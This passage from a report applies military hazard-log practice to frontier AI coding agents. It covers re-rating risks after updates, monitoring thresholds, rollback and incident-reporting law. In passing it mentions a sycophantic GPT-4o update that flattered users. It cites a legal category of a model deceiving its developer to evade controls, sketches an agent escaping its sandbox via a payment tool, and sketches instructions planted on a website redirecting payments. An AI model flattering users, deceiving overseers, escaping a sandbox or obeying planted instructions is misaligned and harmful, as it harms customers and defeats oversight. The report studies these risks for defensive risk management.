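Under the standard's optional Task 106, the contractor links each hazard and mitigation in the log to particular hardware designs or software releases, and keeps a history of every change to an entry. Under Task 304, also optional, the contractor reviews every proposed design change, even a temporary one, along with deficiency reports, mishaps (including those of similar systems) and requests for waivers.

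AI developers could easily overlook the waivers. For example, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. That exemption is a waiver in the Department's terms, so someone should check every row that relies on the filters.

A risk that turns out to be higher than its rating needs a new acceptance. The standard is less clear about a risk that turns out to be lower, because one paragraph requires a new acceptance in that case and another mentions only higher risks. An AI developer should require a new acceptance in both cases, because a lower rating can move later decisions to someone more junior.

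A version of the coding agent consists of its weights, written instructions, tools, filters and usage limits. If each changes once a month, the developer has 60 new versions a year. Checking every row of a 100-row log for each version would take 6,000 checks a year, so the analyst needs a way to tell which rows a change affects.

### What changes, and what the developer can see

| Change | Does the developer see it? | Rows to reopen |
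|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | All of them, since training can alter any behaviour |
| New tools or longer tasks | Yes for its own tools, only partly for customers' tools | Rows that depend on access or session length |
| New filters or instructions | Yes | Rows that rely on them, and rows about interrupted sessions |
| More users, or different ones | It sees their number but not their intentions | All probability levels if use grows, hazard C if new kinds of user arrive |
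| Better ways of drawing out the model's abilities | Only some | Rows that assume the model can't do something |
| Changes in the world, such as more skilled attackers | Not from its own records | Mainly hazard C |

The table gives starting points, but it is more reliable to write down the assumptions behind each rating and reopen the row when one of them fails. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its legal framework, it similarly records foreseeable conditions in which its justification might no longer hold.

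Some assumptions can fail without the developer knowing. The severity rating for hazard A depends on the agent being unable to reach the customer's backups, but a customer can change that by granting one more permission. A small program could check the agent's access at the start of each session and end the session if the agent can reach the backups.

### A ninefold gain with the same weights

A model can become more capable after release even if nobody retrains it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured such a gain in GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in November 2023. The test used 2,294 real problems from public software projects. Given some relevant files and one attempt to write a fix, the model solved 1.31% of them, or about 30.

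The team then gave the same model a set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and software that rejected edits with syntax errors. The model solved 286 problems, or 12.47%. On a smaller set of 300 problems, it solved 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with the team's commands. Most of the gain therefore probably came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest from well-designed tools.

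An analyst who had relied on the first result would have understated the model's ability more than ninefold. If the likelihood of a mishap rises in proportion to that ability, the analyst would also have understated the likelihood by almost a full probability level. OpenAI allows for such gains by treating the result of a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how far above the bound the true ability lies.

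The company's own updates can have a similar effect. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it has built automated tests that it can repeat at the same pace.

### Re-rating the Codex weapons row

Khlaaf and colleagues rated the weapons hazard 1E in 2022 because Codex could write only narrow, tightly specified code. But they had already noticed that Codex sometimes wrote simple helper functions, which they thought might indicate an emerging ability to build larger systems.

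In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This goes far beyond writing narrow, tightly specified code, so the original reason for the E no longer applies, although it doesn't establish that Astra could design a missile.

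The new rating depends on what counts as a weapons system, which the row doesn't define. The ratings below assume a year of public use and no safeguards.

| Kind of weapon | New code | Decision under the Codex rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1D | Upper management accepts or rejects the risk | Judgement: the group still needs materials, a workshop and test flights |
| Software | 1C | Stop operations | The estimate for the coding agent's hazard C, 0.1% to 1% a year |

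Both codes are judgements because Astra's test results don't show how many people would attempt an attack, but an analyst could no longer justify an E.

The proposed controls are out of date too. Rate limits could still slow an attacker, but limiting helper functions would now ruin the product, since any large program is made of many small functions. Astra would need other safeguards, and they would have to lower the probability rating by at least one letter before management could accept the software version of the hazard.

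The Codex team planned to keep evaluating the model, but the published row doesn't state which result would change the rating. Codex failed the team's tests on programs whose parts run simultaneously and on systems of several modules. If the row had required a new rating once a model passed either kind of test, the team would probably have revisited it well before any model reached the Critical threshold.

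### Review dates and triggers

A trigger works only if someone notices the change, so a developer also needs fixed review dates to catch gradual changes, such as attackers becoming more skilled. How often to review a rating depends on how fast it can go out of date. If a hazard's probability might rise tenfold in a year, the estimate could be about 3.2 times too low after six months (the square root of ten) and 1.8 times too low after three. Hazards that change this fast should have a review every three months.

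For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further training, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on the most capable of these models.

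OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. That exception doesn't account for changes outside the model, such as attackers learning to use it better. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, but such plans can change. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch.

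Anthropic does an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model. That trigger makes sense for the catastrophic risks those reports cover, but a new payment tool wouldn't set it off. A hazard log also needs triggers for changes in the model's access and behaviour.

OpenAI tightened safeguards in August 2026 in response to the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's cyber abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Department would call the incident a mishap, and the early signs were new evidence about a known hazard.

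### Signals that arrive before a mishap

With tested copies, the upper bound for hazard A in the limited release is 0.00018 large losses a year, or about one every 5,500 years. Losses would be too rare to check the rating against, so the developer should count the smaller failures that would have to happen first.

One such failure is an unusable copy. The limited release allows 10,000 sessions a day, and the agent copies the customer's files before each one. The rating assumes that no more than one copy in 1,000 is bad, so engineers should expect at most ten bad copies a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing 20 or more in a day is:

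1 − Σ (e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!), summed from k = 0 to 19, ≈ 0.0035

An alarm set at 20 would go off by mistake about once a year. If the failure rate doubled, the alarm would have a 53% chance of going off each day, so engineers would probably find out within a day or two.

For hazard B, the developer can count blocked attempts to connect to unapproved addresses. For hazard C, it can count filter alerts and suspended accounts, but these are harder to interpret. A fall in alerts could mean that there are fewer attackers or that attackers have learned to avoid the filters. Repeated attacks by expert testers would help the developer tell which.

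OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of the company's main safeguards, alongside alignment, sandboxing and blocking. Monitoring adds more information to a hazard log if each signal is tied to a named row and has a threshold for reopening it.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some future changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan has three parts:

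- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of software that examines photographs of skin might add support for new phone cameras once the software reaches a set accuracy on their images. Other significant changes still need a new application.

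A developer could write a similar plan for the coding agent. It might allow a new storage service if engineers restore 3,000 copies from it without a failure and the checking program catches 300 deliberately corrupted copies. Whoever accepted the risk of hazard A would approve the plan once, and engineers could then add services under it without further approval.

The method suits ordinary software around the model better than it suits new weights. Planned changes to a medical device must stay within its intended use, but a frontier model has no such limit. The tests in a plan also cover only expected effects, and new training can change behaviour that nobody thought to test. New weights should therefore go through the full review.

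The FDA also decides which plans are acceptable, whereas an AI developer would approve its own. The representatives chosen for hazards B and C could instead approve a plan before the developer uses it.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

If a risk proves too high, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can remove a tool, shorten tasks, limit access to certain customers, return to an earlier version or switch the model off. It should decide in advance who can order these steps, including at night and at weekends.

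OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the other test results looked good and the company launched it. OpenAI began the rollback three days after the launch, and it took about a day.

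Returning to an old version is safe only if its ratings are still valid. Withdrawal can also cause harm, especially if it stops sessions halfway or if a hospital has come to rely on the agent. The log should have a row for harm from withdrawal, and the developer should rehearse withdrawing the agent.

A developer that releases downloadable weights has none of these powers over the copies. It can remove the model from its website and publish a warning, but people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them. A legal order to withdraw the model would have the same limited effect. The rating at release must therefore allow for tools that don't exist yet and for users who retrain the model.

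The exposure period is also much longer. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of contributing to a fatal attack in any one year. For a single year, this is 1D, Serious. If the copies remain in use for ten years at the same risk, the chance is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005

That is 0.5%, which rates as 1C, High. The yearly risk may fall as defenders improve and attackers move to newer models, or rise as people find better ways to use the old one. A developer unsure which to expect could first run the model on its own servers, then decide whether to publish the weights after a year of monitoring.

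### Legal duties to update and report

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU Code of Practice binds the developers that sign it.

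| Rules | Updating the assessment | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A report by the time a new or substantially modified model is released; a yearly review of the framework, with material changes published within 30 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | A published safety framework | 72 hours |
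| EU Code | A new model report if the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold; for the most capable models, normally every six months | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU Code comes closest to the military rule on changes. If a developer changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier assessment, the developer must finish a new one before putting the changed model on the market.

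The reporting rules would cover the coding agent's hazards unevenly. If a customer lost records worth several million dollars, the loss would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold. If the agent broke into a hospital's systems and a patient died, the developer would probably have to report it in California as a loss of control that caused a death. If the developer had signed the EU Code and the case fell under EU rules, it would also have to report the death within ten days, or within two if the break-in seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

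A break-in that hurts nobody might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The main kind of incident that counts even if nobody is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This leaves out many near misses, which are the best early evidence for a hazard log. The Department of Defense's Task 304 is broader because it also requires contractors to review software deficiencies that haven't harmed anyone.

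GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and near-miss reports would serve that aim well. California may still go further, as the governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

A short deadline also achieves little if the developer doesn't know about the incident. California's 15 days start at discovery, so a developer with no way of detecting incidents could comply without reporting any. The affected organisations may not notice either. Some of those whose systems Anthropic's models entered in 2026 hadn't noticed. OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press.

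### An update to the example release

Suppose the developer of the coding agent wants to raise the maximum task length from four hours to eight and add a tool that lets the agent buy software and services with the customer's money. Neither change alters the model's weights.

| Row | Longer tasks | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| A: damaged data | Reopens | Stays closed |
| B: unauthorised entry | Reopens | Reopens |
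| C: help with an attack | Reopens | Reopens |
| Leaked secrets | Reopens | Reopens |
| Session interrupted by a filter | Reopens | Reopens |
| Effects on users' mental health | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| Wrong payments | Not applicable | New row |

**Damaged data.** If the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of every task roughly doubles the chance of a mistake in each session. The upper bound rises from 0.00018 to 0.00036 large losses a year, which is still rated 2D. But the 6,000 clean sessions each lasted four hours at most, so they provide no evidence about the second half of an eight-hour task, when the agent may be building on an early mistake.

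The copy also becomes less useful, because it could now be eight hours old when the customer needs it. The developer could make a second copy halfway through. Engineers would then expect up to 20 bad copies a day, and the old alarm would go off on about half the days. Raising the alarm threshold to 34 would bring false alarms back to about one a year.

**Unauthorised entry.** A longer task gives the agent more time to look for a way round an obstacle. The payment tool requires new outside connections, which the earlier sandbox tests didn't cover. The agent could also use the tool to buy access or rent a server outside the sandbox. The row stays at 1D only if the sandbox passes new tests.

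**Help with an attack.** An attacker could leave the agent working for longer and have it pay for servers and web addresses. OpenAI's risk tiers for cyberattacks treat long-running campaigns and sustained operations as signs of greater capability, so task length matters even if the model's weights haven't changed. The threat analysts have to estimate the likelihood again.

No test has covered payments, so the analyst starts the wrong-payment hazard at probability level A. If the tool limits each session to $2,000, a single wrong payment is in severity category 4, which gives a rating of 4A, Medium. The limit lowers severity because it caps the loss.

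But the limit doesn't cap the total loss when many sessions fail for the same reason. If someone planted an instruction on a popular website, all 10,000 sessions in a day could pay the same criminal, for a total of $20 million, which is category 1. The developer could add a program that stops all payments to new recipients once those payments total $90,000 in a day, until a person has checked them. The loss would then stay in category 4, provided tests show that the program works.

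The developer would do better to release the two changes separately, because if the alarms went off after a joint release, engineers wouldn't know which change was responsible. Hazards B and C are still at least Serious, so a senior executive has to sign again for each change, with the agreement of the cybersecurity agency and the government's threat analysts. Until then, customers can keep using the current version under the existing signatures.
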